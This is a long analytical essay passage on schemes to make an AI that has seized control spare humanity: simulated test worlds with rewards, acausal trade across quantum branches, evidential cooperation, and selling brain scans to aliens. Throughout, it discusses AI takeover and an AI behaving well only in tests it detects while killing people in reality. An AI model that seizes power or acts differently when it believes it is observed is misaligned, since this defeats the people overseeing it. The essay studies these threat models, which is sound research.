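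The offer can also fail if the AI weighs the stakes. If *C* is 17 billion planets and *R* is still ten, the 91% chance that the AI is in a simulation gives it an expected gain of about nine planets from sparing humans, but the 9% chance that it is in the real world gives it an expected loss of about 1.5 billion.

### Whether the AI could tell the difference

Some carmakers have sold diesel engines with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollutants only during the test. An AI that could recognise a simulation might similarly treat people well in the simulation and kill them in reality.

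Matolcsi considers it very unlikely that an AI could tell whether it was in a simulation, because the simulators control everything it senses and could interfere with its thinking. The AI also can't know what computers exist outside its world, or even whether the laws of physics are the same there. An AI that had spent its whole existence in a simulation would have no memory of reality to compare it with. There is some reason to think that a mature civilisation would have enough computing power to make a simulation convincing. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* that we can set a fairly secure lower limit on that power by assuming only mechanisms that people already understand.

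*Message to Any Future AI* adds that one simulation could contain another. An AI that escaped one simulation still couldn't be sure it had reached the real world, because it wouldn't know how many levels there were.

The AI can reasonably refuse the offer once it has strong enough evidence, short of proof, that its world is real. In the one-planet example, the simulated AIs gain about 100 times as much as the real ones lose, so evidence that favoured reality by more than 100 to 1 would be enough. If the humans had offered only twice the minimum, evidence of more than 2 to 1 would be enough. A more generous offer therefore makes it less important that the simulations are perfect.

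The AI might find some useful evidence without deliberately testing for it. For example, it may notice an inconsistency in old astronomical records, or fail to find one where a simulation would probably have contained it. The longer it takes to bind itself, the more of this evidence it will collect. The proposal allows the AI as much time as it needs because, as Matolcsi acknowledges, making a reliable and permanent change to its own goals basically requires it to solve the alignment problem. An AI just smart enough to take over the world may be unable to do that without becoming much smarter, which the rules forbid. Working on the task could therefore remove the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation, which was its reason to start.

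The simulators could try to make a real AI doubt its conclusions in other ways. They might simulate a universe much smaller than their own, so that any AI would suspect a vastly bigger world outside. They might also tamper with simulated AIs to make them underestimate how often humans succeed. A real AI that reached a low estimate then couldn't entirely trust it. Matolcsi is uneasy about this last idea because he isn't sure anyone has a right to tamper with the minds of the beings they simulate.

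### Simulators who want something else

An AI that believes it is in a simulation may still not know what would please its simulators. Soares saw no particular reason to expect them to reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replied that the AI would ask who was likely to be interested in simulating Earth just before superintelligence, and that the descendants of Earth's civilisation are an obvious answer. Those descendants could be humans or a misaligned AI, depending on which won in the simulators' own past, but he thinks humans would have at least as much reason to run the simulation. He grants that an AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it ignored them all, or obeyed an unfriendly one, but he finds this quite unlikely.

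Simulators who don't care what the AI does to humans have little effect on its decision. Suppose that for every simulation that rewards the AI for sparing humans, there are 50 that offer no reward, and that the AI places no value on planets that exist only inside a simulation. Its chance of being in a friendly simulation falls from 91% to 2%. But sparing humans neither gains nor loses it anything in the 50,000 indifferent simulations, so it is still comparing 10,000 planets gained with 99 given up. Other simulators could cancel the friendly simulators' offer only by rewarding AIs for killing people.

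The most plausible candidate is the AI itself. A commenter pointed out that after taking over, it could simulate its younger self, and that if it wins in most worlds, it would have far more resources for running simulations than humans would. If the 99 victorious AIs each run 10,000 simulations, a young AI is only about 0.1% likely to be in one run by humans.

This might reassure an AI that acts on whatever it thinks most likely, but it doesn't help a paperclip maximiser. If the older AI rewards its simulated younger self for killing everyone, the reward comes out of planets that it would have used for paperclips anyway, so the total number of paperclips doesn't go up. The humans' ten planets would raise the total, because the AI would never otherwise have had them. The same commenter doubted that either side's simulations would change the result of ordinary bargaining, in which a side that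 is unlikely to win gets a correspondingly small share.

### Why the reward can't come from the AI's own concession

In 2022 Soares considered a more ambitious version, in which humans ask the AI that has just defeated them for half the universe. In return, they promise to use part of that half to simulate AIs in its position and reward those that agree. The humans own nothing at that point, so the reward would have to come from what the AI gives them.

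Suppose humans promise to spend 1% of the universe on rewards. An AI that agrees keeps half the universe and gets back another 1%, so it ends up with 51%, while an AI that refuses keeps everything. Even if humans gave back their entire half, the AI would only break even. Running more simulations doesn't help. A million of them might make the AI almost certain that it was in one, but the rewards for all of them would have to come from the same 1%, and none of them would exist unless a real AI had already handed over half its universe.

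Matolcsi accepts this argument. His own proposal avoids the problem because the planets come from worlds where humans never lost control, and because he asks for much less than he offers.

### AIs that would refuse

*Things that could go wrong* (2007), which Nelson published about three weeks before his post on Elga, lists six ways his own plan might fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation. Flawed reasoning might lead it to reject the idea. Its makers, sure that their own world was real, might have programmed it to assume the same, or it might have evolved that assumption because it was useful. Nelson pointed out that AIs in these four cases act irrationally in one sense, since AIs in their situation would on average achieve more of what they wanted by taking simulations seriously. But an AI that was irrational in this way could still destroy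 the world. If it did so and changed its mind afterwards, he thought it might at least recreate a world for people to live in.

His other two cases don't depend on a mistake. In the first, the AI might create a large number of simulated copies of itself. In the second, its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to let anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments. Offering real planets addresses the case of an AI that cares only about things outside simulations, but an AI that refuses all incentives on principle would refuse the planets too.

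An AI might also make itself incapable of considering simulations, so that nobody could influence it through them. This would often be a bad decision by its own standards. Suppose that Nelson's rogue AI is 99% likely to finish its calculation if it uses the whole Earth, and 95% likely if it finds a harmless method. If it ignores simulations and is in one, Nelson switches it off and it fails. So it should ignore them only if it is already at least 96% sure that its world is real.

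Matolcsi worries about an AI that dismisses the offer because it prefers one planet it can see to ten promised by simulators it has never met. He guesses that such an AI wouldn't manage the complicated plotting that a takeover requires. But he admits that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take an argument about simulations seriously. Their example seems a good reason not to rely on his guess, because gaining power mostly takes skill at dealing with people and machines in the world one can see.

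Humans might also be unwilling to give the AI what it wants. No one would need to object to ten planets of paperclips, or even to a universe full of rats on heroin, one of Matolcsi's examples. But an AI that has learned from human data may have strong preferences about what happens to humans or other conscious beings, and giving it ten planets could then be an atrocity. In that case, Matolcsi would promise to look in good faith for a substitute the AI valued equally. An AI that loved fox-hunting might accept thirty planets of unconscious robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. If no acceptable substitute existed, the AI could work this out in advance and would have no reason to cooperate.

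The offer also does little to restrain an AI that is still fighting for control. If about 10²¹ planets are within reach, adding even a trillionth to its chance of winning is worth a billion planets to a linear maximiser, far more than the ten-planet reward it could lose. Matolcsi expects such an AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to winning.

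### A better bargain with a more modest AI

An AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task doesn't need most of the universe, so humans could ask it for much more than the Earth. Matolcsi would ask such an AI to build a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power to it. The successor could be built to protect the old AI and leave it enough room to achieve its goal.

The simulators would then reward AIs according to how much they had conceded. An AI that handed over power would be certain to survive or to complete its task. One that only bound itself to spare the people on Earth would have a 50% chance of the same outcome, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25% chance.

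Suppose that the AI is 91% likely to be in a simulation. Suppose also that, in the real world, it is certain to survive if it keeps power and 99% likely to survive if it hands power over. Its overall chances of survival are then as follows.

| What the AI does | If simulated | If real | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands power to an aligned successor | 100% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Spares humans but keeps power | 50% | 100% | 55% |
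| Harms humans and keeps power | 25% | 100% | 32% |

With these terms, handing over power is the AI's best choice whenever it thinks it is more than about 2% likely to be in such a simulation. Humans would then recover nearly the whole universe, even though the AI had already won. This result depends heavily on the successor being trustworthy. If the AI thought handing over power would reduce its real chance of survival to 50%, it would need to be more than 50% sure it was in a simulation before it preferred handing over power to keeping it and sparing humans.

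The AI could respond by conquering the universe and then running many simulations of its own youth in which every copy gets to live for ever. A paperclip maximiser gains nothing from rewarding itself in simulations, but an AI that cares about its own survival may find this attractive, and it can't run them if it has given up power. Matolcsi doesn't know whether such an AI would hand over power, but he thinks it would at least spare the people on Earth, because this uses very few of its resources and greatly improves its prospects if it is in a simulation run by humans.

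Rewarding AIs for giving back power might encourage them to seize it first, so he would also reward a highly capable AI that chose not to scheme and let its developers align it. The simulators would save a copy of this AI from before training changed its values, revive it outside the simulation, and treat it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power back.

### The people and AIs inside the simulations

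A thousand simulations of a world like this one would contain eight trillion people, all of whom would go through an AI takeover. Matolcsi proposes that simulators should do everything they can to ensure that every being they create is eventually glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans and animals to have no conscious experience, or to be roles played by willing actors from outside. If the AI could detect either arrangement, the simulators would have to create conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering. He acknowledges that not everyone believes later happiness can compensate for every harm.

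Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* describes ways that testing something in a simulation could be more ethical than testing it in the real world. It could protect people outside the test, reduce participants' suffering, or allow participants to consent. The actors in Matolcsi's simulations could consent, but the AI couldn't, because asking it would reveal that it was in a simulation.

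The simulators would have to simulate some conscious AIs, because otherwise a conscious AI that took over a real world could infer that its world was real. Matolcsi therefore thinks the simulators would have duties to the simulated AI even if it refused to cooperate, which is one reason he would give it a server to run on instead of deleting it.

His rule leaves one gap. An AI might be constantly miserable but unwilling to die because it still wanted to turn the universe into paperclips. It could reason that decent simulators would never have created it, conclude that its world was real, and kill everyone. He considers such an AI unlikely and would rather leave this gap than create miserable beings to close it.

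People can apply the same reasoning to themselves. If successful civilisations run many simulations of societies on the verge of advanced AI, anyone living in such a society should suspect that they are in a simulation. Matolcsi finds this argument compelling, but he notes that his own consciousness, which an AI can't observe, is some evidence that he isn't in the kind of simulation he would build. He tentatively concludes that the possibility of being in a simulation shouldn't change how people act.

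The simulators could reduce the number of people involved by running fewer simulations and offering more in each. A paperclip maximiser would value one simulation that gave it 10,000 planets as much as a thousand that each gave it ten, and only eight billion people would have to live through it instead of eight trillion. But an AI that cared mainly about how likely it was to be in a simulation would then have little reason to spare anyone.

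## Payment from worlds where humans kept control

In Matolcsi's plan, the planets come from worlds where humans kept control, and the simulations serve only to make the offer convincing. If an AI can predict what the humans in those worlds will do, those humans can trade with it without simulating anything. They would use some of their resources to make paperclips, or whatever else an AI that took over another world values, provided that it spares the humans there. This works like the trade in gardens and towers, except that the AI's side of the bargain is to leave people alive.

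"Elsewhere" could mean another branch of history or a very distant part of one enormous universe. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches where random events turn out differently, and each branch has a weight that serves as its probability. Humans may keep control in some branches and lose it in others. Nothing can travel between branches or between such distant regions, so the trade again won't work with a CDT agent or with an AI that cares only about its own world.

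Timing is another problem. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* pointed out that an AI gives up most just after taking over, before it is good at predicting distant civilisations. If the successful humans know that its early decisions didn't depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward it. The AI could put off the decision by keeping people only as stored brain scans.

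### Why humans need diminishing returns

Suppose humans control one world, a paperclip maximiser controls another of equal weight, and both have linear returns to resources. In 2022 Soares asked why they would swap half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of what humans value. The trade would give each side half of two universes instead of all of one, so neither would gain, and both would lose if arranging it took any effort.

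Humans can gain from trade if they care about each world separately and have diminishing returns within it. Suppose a world is worth √*s* to them when a share *s* of it serves human goals. Without a trade, they have all of one world and none of the other, which is worth √1 + √0 = 1. If they swap halves with the AI, they have √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, and the AI is no worse off. A much smaller trade can benefit both sides. If humans give the AI two billionths of their world for one billionth of its world, the AI gains a billionth of a world overall. Humans lose about 10⁻⁹ of value in their own world and gain √10⁻⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, in the other, which is over 30,000 times what they lose.

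Humans would give up two billionths to get one billionth only if they minded that the people in one particular world die, even though humans are flourishing in others. Diminishing returns on the total they hold across all worlds would not be enough. The trade reduces that total, so they would refuse it however quickly their returns diminished.

One commenter on Matolcsi's essay doubted that any consistent set of human values would lead to this trade. If it matters only that at least one human civilisation continues, the humans who kept control already have one. If it matters how many there are, they could keep the planets they would have given the AI and use them to build more Earths. Matolcsi thought the commenter was probably right. But he said that his common-sense wish for Earth's society to survive still carried far more than a hundred-millionth of the weight in his moral decisions,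 which was enough to make him want the trade.

### What the successful humans would have to pay

Let *p* be the weight of the worlds where humans keep control, and *f* the fraction of their resources that humans there pay. In the remaining worlds, with weight 1 − *p*, an AI wins and gives up a fraction *c* of its resources to spare humans. Suppose for now that all these AIs want paperclips, have linear returns and value a paperclip equally in every world. They gain from the trade when

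*fp* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If sparing humans delays an AI by a month, *c* is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Humans who gave a ten-millionth of their resources could compensate the AIs if *p* were above about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or one world in 6,000. If they gave everything they had, *p* would need to be only about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or one world in 60 billion.

Soares accepts this form of the argument. He wrote that if humans survive in one part in *X* of reality and pay one part in *Y* of their resources, the AI gains from the offer when 1/(*XY*) is more than the cost of sparing people. In the same discussion, Greenblatt suggested figures he considered conservative, in which evolved life of any kind keeps control in 1% of worlds and pays a millionth of its resources. The payment then comes to 10⁻⁸ of a universe, about 600 times what an AI loses through a month's delay.

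The smallest share that the successful humans could pay depends heavily on how often humans succeed:

| Weight of worlds where humans keep control | Share they must pay if *c* is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Share they must pay if *c* is 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| One in a million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% |
| One in 10 billion | 17% | More than they have |

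The trade therefore takes least from the successful humans when few worlds need rescuing, and most when humans nearly always fail, because the few who succeed must then supply the resources for all the other worlds. For this reason, another commenter called such trades a multiplier on humanity's success rather than a substitute for it. The trades can move resources from worlds where humans won to worlds where they lost, but they can't increase humans' total share. Someone who wants that total to be as large as possible should still concentrate on preventing takeovers.

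### How many worlds humans win

Soares's main objection is that *p* may be far too small. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of keeping control may think the result will be the same in nearly every branch that starts from today, but be unsure which. They needn't think that humans keep control in 20% of those branches. In Soares's analogy, people might allow more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light without concluding that one photon in a billion does.

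To show how quickly humanity's possible offer shrinks as its survival becomes less likely, he imagined that it would survive only if 75 independent, even-odds quantum events all went its way. The weight of the surviving branches would be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. If the survivors had 1.5 × 10²¹ stars and offered all of them, the AIs in the other branches would get the equivalent of about 0.04 of a star each. Ord's highest count of the stars within reach would raise this to two or three stars, still far too little to compensate for a month's delay.

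Matolcsi doubted the odds could be so extreme, and asked why the branches had to split today. Humans whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago could also compensate the AI, as could any civilisation similar enough to have thought of the same plan. He also thought the near future was chaotic enough that humanity would not need 75 lucky accidents. For example, a war over Taiwan might halt chip production, or some government might legalise genetic enhancement and produce people better able to solve the problem.

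Soares later explained that 75 tosses was the point at which survivors would have too little to trade for one star, not his estimate of humanity's chances. He thought that people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching had much worse odds than that. Fifty years earlier, 75 lucky events could very likely have saved humanity, because tiny changes would have caused different people to be born. His best guess was that it would take more than 75 starting from 2024, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

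Matolcsi and Greenblatt then argued that Soares's position didn't fit his choice of career. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's existence reduced the risk of takeover by one part in 10 billion. A little quantum randomness around the time of his conception determined whether he was born, so random events since then should be able to change the outcome in far more than one branch in 2⁷⁵. If *p* were one in 10 billion, the survivors would have to give up 17% of everything for a month's delay, which Greenblatt acknowledged would make trade difficult.

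His argument seems right about the average over everything Soares considers possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating *p* in a world that an AI has taken over. Soares's work might matter only if alignment is moderately difficult. If it is extremely difficult, his work may achieve nothing and almost no branches survive. Soares made a similar point when he said that he chooses his actions for the worlds where they could make a difference.

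Going further back in history raises *p*, because people who split off long ago survive more often, but Soares objected that they also have a huge number of doomed populations to rescue. People who split off recently have the strongest reason to save the victims, because they are almost the same people, but nearly all of them are dead too. Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of surviving worlds to failed worlds matters. This is correct for the budget, because the factor 1 − *p* already counts the populations that need help. It leaves open whether people would give up resources to save strangers whose history diverged from theirs generations ago.

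### Bargaining over a fact that was never in doubt

Suppose that alignment is either easy, in which case humans keep control in every branch, or hard, in which case they lose it in every branch. People don't know which is true, and reasonably put the chance that it is easy at 20%. An AI that has taken over can infer that alignment was hard, and therefore that no branch contains humans who kept control and could pay it.

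The AI can only lose from the trade now that it knows alignment is hard, but the trade would still have looked good before it learned this. It would have expected to gain 2 × 10⁻⁸ of a universe (a 20% chance of receiving 10⁻⁷) and lose about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ (an 80% chance of giving up 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹). The expected gain is about 1,500 times the expected loss.

An updateless agent honours the bargain anyway, because it follows the policy that would have been best on average before it learned which situation it was in. The usual test case is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless player pays after tails, even though doing so then only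 loses $100. A player who considers only what can still happen refuses.

Greenblatt compared the trade between worlds to a version in which the predictor uses the 20th digit of pi instead of a coin. With a quantum coin, the player who sees heads exists in another branch and receives real money. The digit of pi could never have been different, so if it is odd, there is no world where it is even. An AI that cares about all real worlds could therefore trade across quantum branches but still refuse a bargain that depends on whether alignment was hard.

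An AI might not be updateless in this stronger sense. It may never have been unsure how the contest would end, in which case it would have to adopt a point of view it never held. One commenter said that he cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act as though he cared about worlds that don't exist. Another no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory because it has too many unsolved problems, but still considered it better than any other specific proposal.

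### Mutual insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt thought civilisations could agree to insure each other before they knew how competent they were. In his example, three planets each face an independent 50% chance of takeover, and each is willing to give as much as a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. If every planet that avoids takeover gives resources to the AIs on the others in exchange for sparing their inhabitants, everyone survives unless all three planets are taken over, so the chance that a given planet's people die falls from 50% to 12.5%.

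Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour. Healthy people won't let him join their insurance pool, although they might give to his fundraiser. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join the pool at age ten, before he started smoking. An updateless civilisation would honour the agreement it would have wanted at that stage.

Soares compared this to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the small print. He accepts that an agent can sometimes do well by ignoring a particular fact when it makes a decision, such as a distant digit of pi. It should then compare the payment with what it loses by not using that fact. But a civilisation's competence is closely connected with how well it reasons about anything, including the contract, so ignoring its own competence could be a serious loss. Another commenter answered that the aligned AI the civilisation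 had built would make the decision, and that this AI could ignore how competent its makers were without reasoning any less well itself.

Insurance also does little if everyone fails together. If the three planets' fates were perfectly correlated, the chance of death would stay at 50%. Soares thinks something like this is quite likely, because alignment may be too hard for every civilisation that looks about as competent as ours. Greenblatt considered civilisations that seemed, from what we know now, to have the same chance as Earth of keeping control. He expected more than 0.1% of them to keep it, even in the worst tenth of the cases where AI takes over Earth. At 0.1%, each survivor would have to give up about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ of its resources to cover a month's delay on all the other planets.

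### Which goal to pay for

The humans who kept control never meet the AIs they are paying. Soares pointed out that if humans survive in 1% of branches, the other branches won't all contain paperclip maximisers. Perhaps AIs make paperclips in 1% of branches, giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on, and the survivors can't easily work out what killed the people in each branch.

The humans don't have to offer a larger total payment just because the AIs have different goals. If humans control one of 100 equally weighted worlds and 99 AIs with different goals control the others, the humans can divide their payment into 99 equal parts. Each AI then receives *f* ÷ 99 and gives up *c*, so the trade works if *f* is greater than 99*c*, the same condition as when all the AIs wanted paperclips. If there are too many goals to split the payment, the humans in each branch can choose one goal at random.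 Matolcsi's essay proposes sampling from the goals that AIs built by humans might have, and in the comments he suggested using a quantum device to choose. An AI whose goal has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ among the AIs that win would then receive payment in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the human worlds.

This requires the humans to sample each goal about as often as AIs really have it. If only a fraction *a* of what they pay goes to goals that AIs really have, the condition becomes *afp* > (1 − *p*)*c*. Soares expected *a* to be tiny. He compared the problem to guessing the present arrangement of a gas that started in the corner of a box and has since spread out. It's easy to invent a plausible arrangement, but very hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. He thought even a superintelligence might waste all but one part in 2⁵⁰ of its payments on AIs that never existed, or do far worse.

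Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that this was wrong, and Soares conceded while they were working out the terms. If the humans simulate the AIs they invent and reward the ones that spare people, it doesn't matter whether those AIs match any real one. A real AI that can't tell itself apart from the invented ones still gains on average by sparing people. The concession seems right for such an AI, but the argument doesn't apply to one that is certain it is real and considers only whether anyone is putting resources toward its own goal.

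### Whether the successful humans would pay

Even humans with enough resources for the trade might prefer to use them for something else. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since people can enjoy more together than apart. On that view, humans have increasing returns to resources and lose by trading. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, would also refuse, because they could fill ten planets with happy people instead of giving up those ten to save one.

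Matolcsi replied that the trade doesn't need everyone's consent. If the universe were divided equally among the people now alive, 80 of them together would own a hundred-millionth of it. That would cover a month's delay if *p* was above about 0.17%. He was also annoyed by people who warn parents that AI will kill their children but wouldn't commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to making this less likely. He thought they should admit that they care mainly about the rest of the universe.

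It's harder to know what people will want after they have won. Matolcsi feared that once he and his friends were safe, he would decide he was a total utilitarian, so he wanted to bind himself in advance. One commenter compared this to a child who promises to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult would probably keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The commenter answered that adults don't miss such a small sum because extra money matters less to them the more they have, whereas a utilitarian always has another good use for a galaxy's resources. Matolcsi eventually promised to support the plan only if nobody had found a serious new reason against it.

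The successful humans could also help the dead by recreating them, without paying any AI. Soares thought distant allies might prefer this because it avoids the effort of arranging a trade. Whether this is an adequate substitute depends on whether people mind dying if somebody very like them wakes up elsewhere.

Other AIs might compete with the humans' offer, but Matolcsi expected few to outbid humans for the Earth, because humans value that particular planet far more than the metal in it. An AI that wanted staples could promise a paperclip maximiser two planets of paperclips in return for one planet of staples. But an AI with linear returns would lose by giving up two planets for one, and it would have no special interest in the planet humans live on.

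### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

A more general proposal doesn't require the two sides to predict each other in detail. It starts from evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen. An EDT agent also cooperates with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is strong evidence of the copy's. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applied this reasoning to a universe large enough to contain many civilisations that reason alike but want different things. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they are doing the same for ours. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists more recent work on it but notes that it isn't among the organisation's current research priorities.

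The proposal could give an AI a reason to spare humans who have nothing to offer it. In his *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld explained that an agent may help someone who can never repay it, because this makes it more likely that other agents in a similar position will help the agent. Nobody has to check afterwards who cooperated. An AI that had just defeated its makers might therefore spare them as part of a general practice among powerful agents, and expect to benefit from that practice where others hold power.

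In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) worked out when an agent benefits from a compromise. The agent's chance of meeting agents with other goals, multiplied by the value of their help to it, must be at least as large as its chance of meeting agents that share its goals, multiplied by what those agents lose by compromising. For an AI and humans, this is the budget condition again, with *p* now standing for the AI's belief about how often humans are in control. The AI has less reason to cooperate if it takes its own victory as evidence that AIs nearly always win, because *p* is then lower, and it has no reason to cooperate if it is certain that everyone else shares its goals.

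Treutlein also found that uncertainty can reduce the gains quickly. In an example with two kinds of agent and square-root returns, halving each one's belief in the other cuts the gains to roughly a quarter, because each side expects less help and also has less reason to give any. With logarithmic returns the gains fall more slowly. Members of a subgroup can also sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only with each other. If AIs controlled most of the resources, they might do this and leave humans out.

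Matolcsi suggested that our own willingness to pay was partly what would save us. In response, Soares compared humanity to a child watching a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building. The child may think he would do the same if he were big and strong, and he may even decide in a slightly similar way to the fireman, but he deserves almost none of the credit. Soares thinks that distant civilisations able to rescue others would likewise decide for reasons that have very little to do with us.

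The comparison is convincing if the rescuers split off from our history long ago. Matolcsi objected that it fails if they are genetic copies of people alive now, whose decisions would be much more closely linked to ours. The comparison also concerns who deserves the credit, and the woman survives either way. For the AI, however, the strength of the link is crucial, because the AI has to believe that its own decision is evidence about what humans or other agents will do. A mind produced by very different means may think that only near-copies of itself decide as it does. Ordinary acausal trade requires accurate predictions but not this similarity.

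### How language models answer Newcomb-like problems

Researchers have begun to test which decision theory language models favour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a dataset called DTBench, most of which Oesterheld wrote. It has 407 decision theory questions with objectively correct answers, and 130 questions with no agreed answers about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

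According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, Oesterheld and his co-authors found in December 2024 that more capable models were more likely to take one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* described an informal test in 2025 in which every model tested took one box. Its author warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and that different wording might change the answers.

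The *Smoking Thirder* post also tested models from early 2026 on the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. CDT and LDT recommend smoking if one enjoys it, while a simple version of EDT recommends against it because smoking is evidence of having the gene. The models took one box and smoked, a combination that fits LDT better than CDT or simple EDT.

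A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers and found that language models favoured EDT about 84% of the time. The models answered 94% of its EDT questions correctly but only 49% of its CDT questions, so this apparent preference may come partly from trouble working out what CDT recommends.

Training can also change a model's preference between decision theories. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers collected 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those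 that scored above the group's average. This method rewards defection. For example, if eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperating answer averages about −0.07 and a defecting one about 1.07.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT was the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, a form of LDT, in all 100 answers. The researchers stressed that they had used a very simple setting designed to produce the effect, and that later training might easily reverse it.

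These results make it somewhat more plausible that an AI built from a language model would at least understand a trade between worlds. But the models were trained on a great deal of human argument about these problems, and their answers may only reflect the arguments most familiar from that training. A superintelligence could reconsider the question, or further training could have changed its view long before it took over. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem also doesn't imply being updateless. An EDT agent takes one box, but it would keep its $100 after seeing the coin land tails.

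## Sale of humans or their brain scans to aliens

An AI that expands through space for long enough may meet another civilisation that would pay for humans or for recordings of their brains. The AI would receive the payment in its own universe, so even an agent that follows causal decision theory would want it. In 2022 Soares acknowledged that an AI might scan people's brains while killing them and keep the scans to sell to aliens, who might then give the people a small place to live. A year later, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he called this plausible. He added that people who ask why an AI would kill them are usually wondering why it wouldn't leave them alone, trade with them or care about them, and aren't thinking of aliens.

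One commenter thought that calling the sale plausible was a large concession, because people in an alien zoo would be about as well off as if the AI had left them alone and taken everything else. Soares replied that his essay argued only that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them, and that a possible sale to aliens was a separate matter.

He also insists that decision theory would not be what saved humans. The AI would sell because it wanted paperclips, and humans would live again only because someone had compassion for a species that had caused its own destruction. He would rather people hoped for this sale than for payment from distant worlds, because the sale makes it obvious that both depend on the kindness of strangers.

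### How far away the buyers are

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate. It models "grabby" civilisations, which start at random places, expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only when they meet each other. Life must complete several very unlikely steps before such a civilisation can arise. With *n* steps, the chance that life in a given region has completed them all by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ.

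The model has three parameters. Hanson and his co-authors estimate *n* mainly from the timing of events in Earth's history, and settle on 6 as a cautious middle value. They set the overall rate by treating the present as a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that astronomers see no altered regions in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, whereas fast ones would arrive soon after their light, so the lack of sightings suggests that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

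On these estimates, an AI that set out from Earth would meet its first neighbour in about 200 million to 2 billion years and end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. In a version with *n* = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the meeting has a 50% chance of happening between 490 million and 2.2 billion years from now. The AI's frontier would then be roughly 240 million to 1.1 billion light years from Earth, ignoring the stretching of space. The chance of a meeting within 19 million years is 1%.

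The argument for the model is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. Most advanced life should arise long after today unless something stops latecomers, and grabby civilisations would stop them by filling the universe first. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that the model limits how densely expanding civilisations can be spaced, but argues that machines might spread inconspicuously. In that case, we could infer little about their speed from an empty sky. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains any other civilisation. If it contains none, the AI will have no buyer for humans or their brain scans.

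### Scans as an option

An AI that stored human brain scans would be doing something similar to buying a financial option, in which the buyer pays a small sum now for the right to make a particular trade later. The AI would give up a few resources at the start for a chance to sell the scans much later.

Storing the scans would take almost none of the AI's resources. All eight billion human brains together weigh about 11 million tonnes, as much as an asteroid around 200 metres across, and the scans need not weigh more than the brains. The AI would lose more by waiting to scan everyone before its industry killed them. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans as uploads would take a trillionth of the AI's resources, which is equivalent to a delay of about two days. Scanning everyone and storing the scans should take no longer than that.

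The delay matters more if aliens are expanding towards Earth, because it moves the meeting point closer to Earth. If the AI and its neighbour expand at the same speed and would otherwise meet after *T* years, an AI that sets out *d* years late loses at most 3*d*/(2*T*) of its eventual territory. The table applies this to both ends of Hanson and colleagues' range, using their average of 100 million stars per galaxy (most galaxies are small).

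| | Neighbours close | Neighbours far away |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the meeting | 200 million | 2 billion |
| Galaxies the AI ends up with | 100,000 | 30 million |
| Loss from a two-day delay to scan everyone | 400 stars | 12,000 stars |
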